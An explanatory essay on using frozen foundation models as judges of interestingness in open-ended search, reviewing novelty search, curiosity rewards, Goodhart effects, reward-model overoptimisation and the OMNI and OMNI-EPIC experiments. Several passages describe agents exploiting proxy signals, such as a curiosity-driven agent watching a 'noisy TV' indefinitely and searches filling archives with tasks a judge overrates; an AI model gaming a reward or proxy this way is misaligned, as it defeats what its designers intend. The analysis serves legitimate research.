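# Foundation-Model Judges of Interestingness Far from Their Training Data

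## Why open-ended search needs a judge of interestingness

Open-ended search is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a program keeps producing new things without a final goal. An ordinary search stops once it finds the shortest route or the best chess move, but an open-ended search should keep producing things that are both new and worthwhile. The field's model is natural evolution, which *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature. The products of an open-ended search, called artifacts, may be tasks, images, programs, texts or research ideas.

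An open-ended search can produce far more artifacts than anyone could look at, so something has to decide which ones to keep. Since 2023, several research groups have used a foundation model for this, meaning a large model, such as a language model, that is trained on broad data and used for many tasks. In this role the model is called a judge. It reads an artifact and judges whether it is interesting, meaning both novel relative to what came before and worth pursuing. The judge learned what counts as interesting from human data, but the search is supposed to move beyond that data, and it is far from clear that the judge's verdicts stay valid as it does.

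### The archive and its stepping stones

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps, and then a bridge with moving segments. The system then combined the two into a bridge with both features, and the robot learned to cross that as well, starting from the skill it had learned on the moving bridge.

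The archive is the store of tasks that makes this possible. It grows throughout the search, new tasks build on those already in it, and the judge assesses novelty against it. In Faldor and colleagues' system, the archive also holds tasks the robot failed. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The two simple bridges are stepping stones, which are artifacts that make later and better ones possible.

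Stepping stones are hard to recognise in advance. Stanley, one of the field's founders, says in lecture slides that they "almost never resemble the final product". Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed that a search can therefore fail when it rewards closeness to its goal. They evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a hard maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, evolution usually got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. When they instead rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, it solved the maze in 39 of 40. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) reports a similar result for obstacle courses. Agents trained directly on a hard course often stopped early in the course, although the open-ended search that produced it had also produced an agent able to finish it.

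So closeness to a goal is a poor guide to what is worth keeping, even when there is a goal. The search needs some other criterion, and for about three decades researchers tried to express one as a formula.

### Formulas for interest, and how they fail

Lehman and Stanley's formula, the core of what they call novelty search, measures distance. The designer picks a description of behaviour, such as the point where the robot ends up. The novelty of a new individual x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the archive and the current population:

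ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. A high score means that x sits in a thinly visited region. For a two-legged robot that cannot yet walk, falling over in a new way earns a reward, and once the search has used up the ways to fall, only staying upright is new.

Novelty search can fail when the space of possible behaviours is unbounded. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could leave it and reach new positions that counted as novel but required no skill at navigating. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. (Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100.) In the enclosed maze, recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once had barely hurt performance, so a more detailed description of behaviour was not the cause. Part of the judgement about which novelty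 mattered had come from the walls, and another part comes from the designer, who chooses what to measure. For this reason, *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of whoever wrote the description.

Curiosity formulas drop the hand-made description and reward surprise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave an agent the reward −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ). The reward is larger when the agent's predictive model assigned less probability to the next observation (in the encoded form φ), given the current observation xₜ and the action aₜ. This worked surprisingly well in video games, but it fails when the agent encounters a "noisy TV", a screen showing random images. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so if it has the remote control, it can keep collecting reward indefinitely.

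The first remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward learning progress, which is a decrease in prediction error over time. Static never becomes easier to predict, so an agent gets no reward for watching it. Other remedies solve only part of the problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity signal that would lead an agent to ignore a screen flipping between a few preset pictures, but could keep it forever in front of a screen showing an endless series of new ones.

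*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) defines learning progress, for a robot with a list of tasks, as the change in its probability of success at a task. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) computes this from a fast and a slow running average of the success rate. It reweights both averages to magnify changes at low success rates, then takes the absolute difference between them. Tasks the robot has mastered and tasks it cannot begin to do both score near zero, so the tasks that score higher are those at the edge of its abilities.

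A formula that rewards learning progress still does not single out the tasks worth learning. Suppose a robot can kick a ball into a goal from one spot. If the ball is moved a little to the left, the robot's success rate drops, then climbs again with practice. The formula counts that climb as progress, so the robot gets more practice, and this can be repeated with endless new spots. Faldor and colleagues use this example of tasks that are learnable but pointless, and Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent endlessly rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The walls of a maze limit how many such variants exist, but there is no limit when a task can be anything a sentence can describe.

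Other formulas measure how much the system as a whole learns from an artifact. Compression progress, for example, is the number of bits an artifact saves in describing all the data so far, counting the size of the model. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) favours this approach and also points out its main weakness. The measure can be calculated only after training, but a search must decide beforehand where to direct its effort. Training a second model to predict the measure is possible but awkward, because each example may require a full training run and an artifact is no longer instructive once the system has learned from it.

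In each of these cases, an engineered signal defines what counts as progress, as *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes of such methods generally. Zhang and colleagues connect the failures to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer has seen artifacts up to time t and predicts the artifact at a later time T, with expected error E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is novel if, for any fixed t and any T, the artifact at some still later time T′ is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always makes prediction easier: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t′ falls between t and T. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. For example,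 if a machine designs aircraft, a mouse finds the designs novel but learns nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learnable, and an alien who already knows everything about flight can follow them but finds nothing new.

Interest appears in this definition only through ℓ, the rule for scoring errors, which the observer chooses. An observer who scores predictions by the skill a task requires will see nothing new in another ball position. The definition is precise but leaves open which differences matter, which the formulas could not specify either.

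### Asking a model instead

People can judge which results are interesting. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, noted that novelty search gets lost in very large spaces, so they had a person pick the promising robot behaviours from the candidates it generated. The combination solved mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. But people tire, typically after 10 to 20 generations in a session. Even Picbreeder, a website that spread the work of breeding images over many visitors, needed a person to look at every choice. An open-ended search would need people to keep judging indefinitely.

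Zhang and colleagues proposed using a foundation model as a substitute, which they call a model of interestingness. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and foundation models train on enormous amounts of that writing. The models, they argue, therefore "*already* internalize human concepts of interestingness", so nobody has to define the concept to use it. They describe the environment to the model, list what the robot already does well, and ask which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. With the ball-kicking robot, the hope is that the model will reject the hundredth kicking position for the same reason a person would.

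The judge's weights are frozen during the search in these systems, so it receives information about new artifacts only through its prompt. Faldor and colleagues think a frozen judge could generalise well beyond human data if its prompt draws on a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave the question to future research. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are more doubtful. They argue that something can be informative to a human without being informative to a machine, and that it is unclear how well a language model can identify promising directions in domains where people have not yet developed intuitions.

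### Three ways to be far from the training data

That disagreement is hard to settle while "beyond human data" stays vague. A judge's training distribution is the range of data it was trained on and how often each kind occurs. An artifact can be far from that distribution in at least three senses.

A proposed task may be of a kind unfamiliar to the judge. Suppose a robot's world acquires a rule that nobody has written about, such as a floor whose friction depends on how long ago the robot last jumped. The judge can read the description, but little in its training helps it predict whether mastering such a floor would lead to further skills. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) warns that a foundation model's assessments of its own proposals may not be calibrated for candidates outside the observed data.

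An artifact may also depend on knowledge later than the judge's training cutoff, the date at which its data ends, even if the artifact is of an ordinary kind. If a laboratory published the gapped, moving bridge last month, a judge whose data ends last year may rate it as new because the publication is not in its data. Showing the judge the recent literature could correct this error, but it would help much less if the judge has no basis for assessing the unfamiliar floor.

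In the last sense, artifacts are far from the training data because of how they were produced. If a judge slightly overrates tasks with colourful descriptions, the flaw hardly matters in a random sample of tasks. But a search that keeps whatever the judge rates highly, and builds new tasks from what it kept, applies the judge hundreds of times, so the archive may fill with overrated tasks. Each task might look familiar, yet the collection as a whole is unlike anything in the training data, because repeated selection has concentrated the cases the judge gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem in their own proposal, where the model of interestingness may stop being a good indicator of what is interesting once a task generator is trained to score well on it.

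A long search can drift in all three ways at once, but evidence about one kind of drift may not apply to the others. For example, a judge that handles last month's research papers well may still fail when a search optimises against it.

### What a valid verdict would be

Validity is the degree to which a judge's verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. Interestingness combines novelty and worth, and showing that a judge tracks each one requires different evidence.

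A patient investigator can check whether a task is novel by searching the archive for one sufficiently like it, as with the moving bridge. Deciding what counts as "sufficiently like" takes judgment, as in the example of the ball positions. The investigator also has to specify which record to search, because a task can be new to the archive but already known in robotics. Still, an investigator can plant disguised duplicates and count how many the judge catches, or have specialists search the literature and compare their findings with the judge's.

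Judging worth is closer to forecasting. To call the gapped bridge worthwhile is to predict that learning to cross it will prove useful, perhaps many tasks later. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a precursor to wings, which an ordinary evolutionary search discards because it improves nothing yet. They add that worth depends on circumstances. For example, gears on a bicycle are an innovation only where there are hills and riders who want to climb them. Human verdicts given at the time are therefore weaker evidence of worth. They are easy to collect, but they show only whether the judge agrees with people, who may also be wrong. Later outcomes, such as which tasks became ancestors of many others or whether the trained robot does better elsewhere, are more direct evidence but take far longer to collect.

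Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, works out such a test for mathematics. He treats interest as a hidden quantity that can be inferred from what a community singles out, for instance by naming a theorem or listing it among a file's main results. This relies on an assumption he calls monotone selection, that the more interesting a result is to a group, the more likely the group is to single it out. He separates features available as soon as a theorem is proved from those that depend on its later use, because a search has only the former when it must choose. He also hides theorem names from the language models he tests, since a model might rate a theorem highly because it is famous. In any test on old artifacts, a judge could score well by recognising the winners, which would not help it judge new artifacts. Gangloff also treats agreement among evaluators as limited evidence,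 because evaluators from one culture may have learned to value the same things.

Most of these tests will miss stepping stones that the judge wrongly rejects, because the system discards those tasks before any training and never discovers what they would have led to. When the judge approves a dull task, the robot trains on it, so researchers can notice the waste. To measure the losses from wrong rejections, someone has to pursue a sample of the rejected artifacts anyway and see what develops from them.

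## What theory predicts for a fixed judge and a moving archive

Pursuing rejected artifacts takes time and money, so it helps to know in advance which mistakes to look for. Theory can show how good the reasons are for expecting a frozen judge to stay valid, and how a search could turn the judge's small errors into large ones, but it cannot settle whether the judge does stay valid.

### Reasons to expect a frozen judge to generalise

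Faldor and colleagues have little direct evidence for their conjecture that a judge shown a growing archive "could generalize well outside the distribution of human data". They searched online for the environments their system had built and did not find them, which suggests that the model generated original tasks but doesn't show that the judge was right.

Better support comes from the idea that judging is often easier than making. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a rule that scores answers can be simpler than a procedure that produces good ones, and a simpler rule should take fewer examples to learn. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to verify solutions without learning to generate them. In its experiment, models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every point of a network exactly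 once) but could not produce any.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, looked for the same gap in fiction. They compared the average quality of a single story by a model, G, with the average quality of the story the model picks from N of its own attempts, V(N). Judging is easier than generating if V(N) > G for some N. They had two small language models each write several stories per prompt, compare every pair of their own stories and pick the one with the most wins. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, as a proxy for true quality. It preferred the picked stories to single attempts more than half the time, even when N was 2, and the advantage grew with N. So a model can recognise better work than it usually produces. But GPT-5.2 also learned from human writing, so the agreement may partly reflect shared taste. Every candidate was also a story the small model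 could already write.

The gap is not universal either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another in which models generated better than they verified. Interestingness is also harder to check than a Hamiltonian cycle, which contains everything needed to check it, because the description of a bridge task does not include what the robot will learn from it. The argument therefore supports verdicts on novelty, which the judge can reach by comparing a task with the archive, more than verdicts on worth.

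Comparison offers another reason for optimism. Motwani and colleagues point out that choosing the better of two artifacts is informative even when their absolute quality is unclear. Suppose a judge misjudges every task on an unfamiliar floor by the same amount b. It scores task A at w_A + b and task B at w_B + b, where w is the true worth, so the difference is still w_A − w_B and the judge still picks the better task. However, the error cancels only if both tasks share it. If the search has to choose between the unfamiliar floor and another bridge, all of b remains in the difference, and a search has to make such choices to decide where to go next.

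### What an archive in the prompt can teach

A frozen judge can adapt only by in-context learning, picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had to infer a linear rule from example pairs. Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a set angle of one fixed direction. Networks trained with an angle below about 120 degrees did well only on rules from the training region, while those trained with a larger angle did equally well on all rules. Noise in the examples raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

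This shows that in-context learning can generalise beyond the training data if that data is diverse enough. The extent of the generalisation is less impressive, because a region of 120 degrees already contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. But some generalisation began at 45 degrees, where the region contains less than 1% of them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* They tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions unlike those in its training, and it behaved as though it were adjusting a familiar kind of function to fit the examples. If judges work this way, an archive could help a judge choose the most suitable human standard of interest it already knows, perhaps a roboticist's instead of a game reviewer's, but could not give it a new one.

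These are toy experiments, and neither tested judgments of interest. Their examples also came with correct answers, which an archive lacks. The archive records which tasks the judge accepted and whether the robot learned them, but not which were worth learning. If the judge overrates colourful tasks, the archive will fill with them, and the judge may then use them as its standard.

The learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an observer who keeps learning from the whole history. They illustrate how this can fail with a person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full and the reader has forgotten the definition of a derivative, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand, even though the reader has read more articles.

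A frozen judge has a similar limit. Faldor and colleagues show their judge a fixed number of the archived tasks most similar to the new one, so it sees a smaller share of the history as the archive grows. This does little harm to verdicts on novelty, as long as the retrieval step finds the near-duplicates. It matters more for verdicts on worth, because the pattern of which kinds of task led to further skills spans the whole archive. Faldor and colleagues expect that future prompts may hold all of it, but the judge would still have to learn from it in context.

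Hughes and colleagues argue that producing novelty and learnability requires "continual online adaptation", but also that a model could recombine ideas from its context in an open-ended way if it had an external measure of validity. A frozen judge cannot provide that external measure for its own verdicts.

An observer that learned from everything it saw might still fail to recognise which behaviour is worthwhile. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead count only the information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. This definition rules out useless novelty, but it requires a reward, and open-ended search uses a judge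 because no reward is available.

### How selection finds the judge's errors

Zhang and colleagues expect from Goodhart's law that "any model will have pathologies uncovered once it is a target metric". Made-up numbers can show the simplest way this happens.

Suppose the true worth of artifacts follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is the worth plus an independent normal error with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected worth of an artifact with score s:

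E[worth | s] = s · Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error)).

The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The top-scoring artifact has an expected score of about 3.6 and an expected worth of 3.6/1.25, or about 2.9. With a worse judge, whose error has a standard deviation of 2, the expected score rises to about 7.2, but the expected worth falls to 7.2/5, or about 1.4.

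A perfect judge would find an artifact worth about 3.2. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the general rule that an imperfect judge's gain is the perfect judge's gain times the correlation between the imperfect judge's scores and true worth. Simulations matched the rule closely. In the example, the correlation is 0.89 for the better judge and 0.45 for the poor one, so even the poor judge does much better than picking at random.

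The danger is greater when one search produces both kinds of artifact, because selection then favours the kind the judge scores less reliably. Suppose the search produces 1,000 familiar artifacts, which the judge scores with the small error, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones of equal true quality, which it scores with the large error. The best familiar artifact typically scores about 3.6, and about 50 unfamiliar ones score higher. If the search keeps the 50 highest-scoring artifacts, nearly all of them will be unfamiliar.

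The strength of this effect depends on how strict the judge is. If the judge passes every artifact that scores above 0, half of each group passes and the unfamiliar artifacts have no advantage. With a pass mark of 1, about 190 familiar and 330 unfamiliar artifacts pass. With a pass mark of 3.6, about 1 familiar and 50 unfamiliar artifacts pass. Faldor and colleagues' judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a lenient version of it would be much safer than a search for the highest score.

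With normal errors, expected worth always rises with the score, so stricter selection never makes the winner worse. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can. They treated one large reward model (a model that scores answers as people would) as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stricter, the true reward first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the true reward R followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection has moved the answers from their original distribution. R peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers the true reward.

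Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, could also contribute. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely cause is one extreme term. If only the judge's errors have heavy tails, a very high score is probably the result of a very large error.

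Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a bleaker result for a fixed objective that only approximates what its designer wants. Under their conditions, an agent that fully maximises the objective does worse than one that acts with no information, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the real goal. Limiting the agent's capability avoids this and produces good outcomes. A search that only filters tasks is far from full maximisation, so the theorem is more relevant to stronger searches than to existing ones.

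### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging repeated verdicts from the judge reduces error only if the error changes from one verdict to the next. If the verdicts are independent, averaging 16 of them reduces an error of 2 to 2/√16 = 0.5, which would make the unfamiliar artifacts as easy to judge as the familiar ones. But a frozen model may make the same error on a task every time.

Now suppose that half of 2,000 artifacts have colourful descriptions, that the two halves are equally good on average, and that the judge adds 2 points to each colourful artifact. Every verdict also has a random error of 2. With one verdict per artifact, about 45 of the 50 highest scores go to colourful artifacts, where a fair judge would choose about 25. Averaging 16 verdicts shrinks the random error and so raises the average worth of what the search keeps. But averaging leaves the bonus at 2, and with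 less random error to offset it, practically all 50 places go to colourful artifacts. The next generation builds on those 50, so the plain artifacts disappear, along with anything they might have led to. If the bonus also grows with the amount of colour, the search will tend to keep adding more, as with the overlong answers.

A judge could also make the opposite error and underrate unfamiliar artifacts. Suppose it scores both groups with a small random error but takes 2 points off every unfamiliar artifact. The best unfamiliar artifact, worth about 3.2, would then typically score about 1.2 and rank behind about 130 familiar ones. Since only the order matters, the penalty is equivalent to a 2-point bonus for familiar artifacts, and averaging does not remove it either. The search stays near familiar artifacts, where the judge is most reliable, so the judge's verdicts may look excellent even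 though the search isn't exploring anything new.

Correcting for a known random error has a similar effect. By the formula above, a well-calibrated judge would multiply familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.2. That gives the best estimate of each artifact's worth, but few unfamiliar artifacts rank highly enough to be tried. The table shows the result in each case when the search keeps the 50 highest-ranked of 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar artifacts, with worth rounded to the nearest 0.05.

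| How the judge scores unfamiliar artifacts | Unfamiliar artifacts among the 50 | Average worth of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| As accurately as familiar ones (error 0.5) | about 25 | 2.10 |
| With a larger random error (2) | 49 or 50 | 0.95 |
| With the larger error, after correcting for it | 0 or 1 | 1.85 |
| With an error of 0.5, but 2 points too low | 0 or 1 | 1.85 |

In the example, underrating unfamiliar artifacts does little harm in the short run, while overrating them does more. But the example leaves out stepping stones. If the unfamiliar artifacts are the ones that open up new skills, the loss from ignoring them grows with every generation.

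### How each error would show in data

If the judge makes larger random errors on unfamiliar artifacts, the ones it scores highest would turn out to be worth well below their scores. Its scores for a random sample of unfamiliar artifacts would still be right on average. Researchers could check for this by plotting later outcomes, such as the skills a task led to, against the judge's original scores. In the example, each extra point of score corresponds to 0.8 points of worth for familiar artifacts but only 0.2 for unfamiliar ones.

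If a judge scores descriptions higher for their style, its repeated verdicts may agree closely and still be wrong. Rewriting a description without changing the task, then checking whether the score changes, tests for this bias. Over a long search, the favoured style should also become more common and scores should rise, while outcomes stay flat.

Underrating is harder to detect, because the artifacts that the search keeps turn out well. The archive would stop spreading into new areas, but that could also happen because the inventing model had run out of ideas. The calibrated judge and the biased judge in the last two rows of the table look the same to anyone who examines only the kept artifacts. To tell the two judges apart, researchers would have to pursue a random sample of rejected unfamiliar artifacts. These should do about as well as the judge estimated if it is calibrated, and better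 if it is biased against them.

### Updating the judge with human feedback

Zhang and colleagues propose repairing the judge as the search proceeds, a method they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. The judge starts as a foundation model that has already learned something about human interests. People evaluate its verdicts, the developers fine-tune it on those evaluations, and they repeat this "as often as necessary". The method is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train a system on something they can recognise but not define, such as a good backflip. Zhang and colleagues hope that the updates, besides correcting errors, would teach the judge about skills it had not yet learned.

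The cost depends on when people give the feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse the case where they give all of it in advance. Selection guided by M human comparisons can raise true reward by at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward, K limits how far selection may move from the original distribution, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. To make use of a larger K, the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with it. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model replaced the human judges, fitted the predicted dependence on M well.

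Picking the best of 10 artifacts corresponds to a K of about 1.4. If a search did this in every generation and these values of K added up, the number of comparisons needed would quadruple each generation and grow more than a millionfold over ten. Nobody could collect enough comparisons to prepare a judge in advance for a long search.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal avoids part of this problem by collecting feedback on the artifacts the search has reached. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work, but Gao and colleagues roughly estimate its effect. If developers divide a fixed amount of optimisation among k successive reward models, each trained on fresh feedback, the final true reward rises in proportion to log k. This estimate assumes every new model is as good as the last. The updates reduce losses from distribution shift but not from random error.

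Suppose a search produces 10,000 tasks and updates its judge after every 200, the length of Faldor and colleagues' long run, for a total of 50 updates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, though a judge that starts with more knowledge may need fewer. At 2,000 comparisons per update and one minute each, people would spend about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. A laboratory could afford that. But doubling the number of updates would double the labor and raise log k only from 3.9 to 4.6, and an endless search would need human comparisons indefinitely.

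The assumption of one minute per comparison is also optimistic. Hughes and colleagues warn that people must at least partly understand new artifacts to guide a system, and that this becomes harder as the artifacts grow more complex. If they are right, people's verdicts would become slower and less reliable as the judge came to depend on them more.

Motwani and colleagues tried an approach that takes fewer resources, keeping the judge frozen but changing its criteria. They trained a small language model to write stories, and a frozen copy of the original model chose the better story in each pair. Every 100 training steps they added a new criterion, which received half the total weight. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training against a fixed set of criteria levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5%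 of the time. So a frozen judge can stay useful for longer if its criteria keep changing. However, the list of criteria was fixed in advance, and an open-ended search would need new ones indefinitely.

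## What the designers' own experiments show

The researchers who built these judges also ran the first experiments on them. The three best-documented systems are OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, which choose tasks for a learning agent, and Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), which evolves short texts. The designers mostly tested whether a search does better with the judge than without it. This is easier to measure than whether the judge's verdicts are right, but it is weaker evidence because even a poor judge usually beats picking at random.

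### OMNI: thinning out a list of tasks

In OMNI's main experiments, the list of tasks is fixed and the judge selects which ones get training time. Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat an interesting one a set number of times ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 near-impossible tasks, which the agent always failed.

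The system first weights each task by learning progress, giving high weights to tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing quickly. It then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. The task the agent does best goes into the interesting set first. The judge, GPT-3, receives that set as a list of things the player already does well, and marks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. The agent's best task among those still unsorted then joins the interesting set, and the process repeats until none are left. If "collect wood" goes in first, GPT-3 should mark "collect 2 wood" and its other repeats as boring, and "place table" might go in next.

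The system multiplies the weight of every task the judge labels boring by 0.001, then rescales all the weights into probabilities. If collecting wood and its nine repeats all show the same learning progress, the repeats take up 90% of the agent's practice on wood without the judge and less than 1% with it.

With the judge, the agent learned 82 tasks in 100 million steps of training, where a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. It learned 55 with learning progress alone and 4 with tasks drawn uniformly at random. Of the 15 interesting tasks, it learned 14 with the judge, 9 with learning progress alone and 3 with random tasks. With the judge it also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can reliably collect wood once can do it again. These figures measure what the agent can do, so they do not depend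 on how the judge classifies tasks.

These experiments reveal less about how GPT-3 itself judges interestingness, because its prompt contained three worked examples that each labelled repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. The model only had to extend that pattern to other materials and tools.

The same is true of the second test, in BabyAI, a grid world of coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each BabyAI task is a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. GPT-4 was the judge, and was told in its prompt that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. With this judge, the agent learned 8 of 1,364 tasks, compared with 4 using learning progress alone and 1 using uniform sampling.

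### Checking the judge against an oracle

Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with an oracle, a hand-written rule that sorts the tasks as the designers would. The oracle gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter and to the single-instruction tasks in BabyAI, and cut the weight of every other task to a thousandth. Agents trained with the judge did about as well as agents trained with the oracle, and all but one of the statistical comparisons showed no significant difference.

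The prompt and the oracle are based on the same idea, which makes this agreement less impressive. BabyAI has four kinds of instruction. Once the agent has mastered each kind on its own, every longer task recombines mastered ones, so it counts as boring under both the prompt's rule and the oracle's. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can replace a rule that the designers could have written themselves.

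Two variations on Crafter are more informative. In one, Zhang and colleagues added 105 compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, to the boring ones. The worked examples from the main test include no compound tasks, but OMNI still did almost as well as the oracle.

In the other variation, the designers added renamed versions of existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the renamed tasks as boring, as most people would. But this agent had no prior knowledge of language, so it perceived "gather wood" and "collect wood" as unrelated commands and had to learn each separately. With the judge, it learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone and far fewer than the oracle's 389. When the designers added a note to the prompt that the agent perceives synonyms as completely different, the total rose to 393.

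GPT-3 had applied a standard suited to human players to a learner that is not human. Such errors are to be expected if, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber object, humans and machines may find different things informative. A small change to the prompt fixed the problem, which gives some support to the idea that context can correct a frozen judge. But the designers had an oracle that showed something was wrong. Without it, they might have blamed the shortfall on difficult tasks.

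OMNI's last experiment took place in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. It had no oracle because the list of tasks was unlimited. GPT-4 received the tasks the agent could and could not yet do, proposed three new ones that should be learnable and interesting, and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%. Agents trained with the two comparison methods, which drew on randomly generated tasks, learned 2 and 0.

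| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | With the judge | With the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 | no significant difference from the judge |
| Crafter with compounds | 6 | 67 | 96 | 101 |
| Crafter with synonyms | 80 | 302 | 307, then 393 with the corrected prompt | 389 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 | almost no significant difference from the judge |
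| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 | none |

The kitchen result provides little evidence about interest. A random task could chain up to ten conditions, such as picking up a butter knife, moving it to a side table and then putting a knife in a pot. GPT-4's proposals included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. An agent will learn more tasks like GPT-4's because they are easier, whether or not they are interesting. The experiment also evaluated each method only on the tasks it had sampled. To separate interest from difficulty, the designers would have needed a comparison in which GPT-4 proposed tasks that were learnable but dull.

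### OMNI-EPIC: judging tasks as they are invented

OMNI-EPIC extends this last design by having language models write the whole environment, including the objects, the physics and the reward. Faldor and colleagues also added a separate judge that assesses each task after the system has generated it.

A cycle starts from a random task in the archive. An embedding model has converted every archived task into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar tasks have similar vectors. The system uses these vectors to retrieve five learned and five failed tasks similar to the starting one. From these ten, the language model Claude 3 Opus proposes the next task and writes its code. The new task may duplicate one stored elsewhere in the archive, so the system retrieves the ten archived tasks most similar to it and shows them to the second judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4o reasons in writing about whether the new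 task is interesting and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the system discards the task without training on it.

According to the prompt, a task can count as interesting if it is novel compared with the old tasks, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful by human standards. This is a low bar, since a dull task can pass by being hard. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected only 1. Because the judge accepted 22 of 23 tasks, selection had little chance to exploit its errors. But the judge also filtered out very little, so most of the effect of asking for interesting tasks must have come from the prompt of the model that proposed them.

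Training took about an hour per task on two graphics processors, so Faldor and colleagues also ran 200 iterations without training, assuming that the robot would succeed at every task. The tasks spread from kicking a ball into a goal to moving targets, deliveries and crossings over platforms. None of the three starting tasks in that run had moving objects, but many later ones did.

Some of the tasks were very similar. In several, the robot had to fetch an object and bring it back, once outdoors, once through connected rooms within five minutes, and once across two levels within three. Faldor and colleagues regard these as interesting variations, and the different terrain may well demand different skills. A stricter reader might consider the changes trivial, like moving the ball a little to the left. No one trained a robot on these tasks, so the run doesn't show which view is right.

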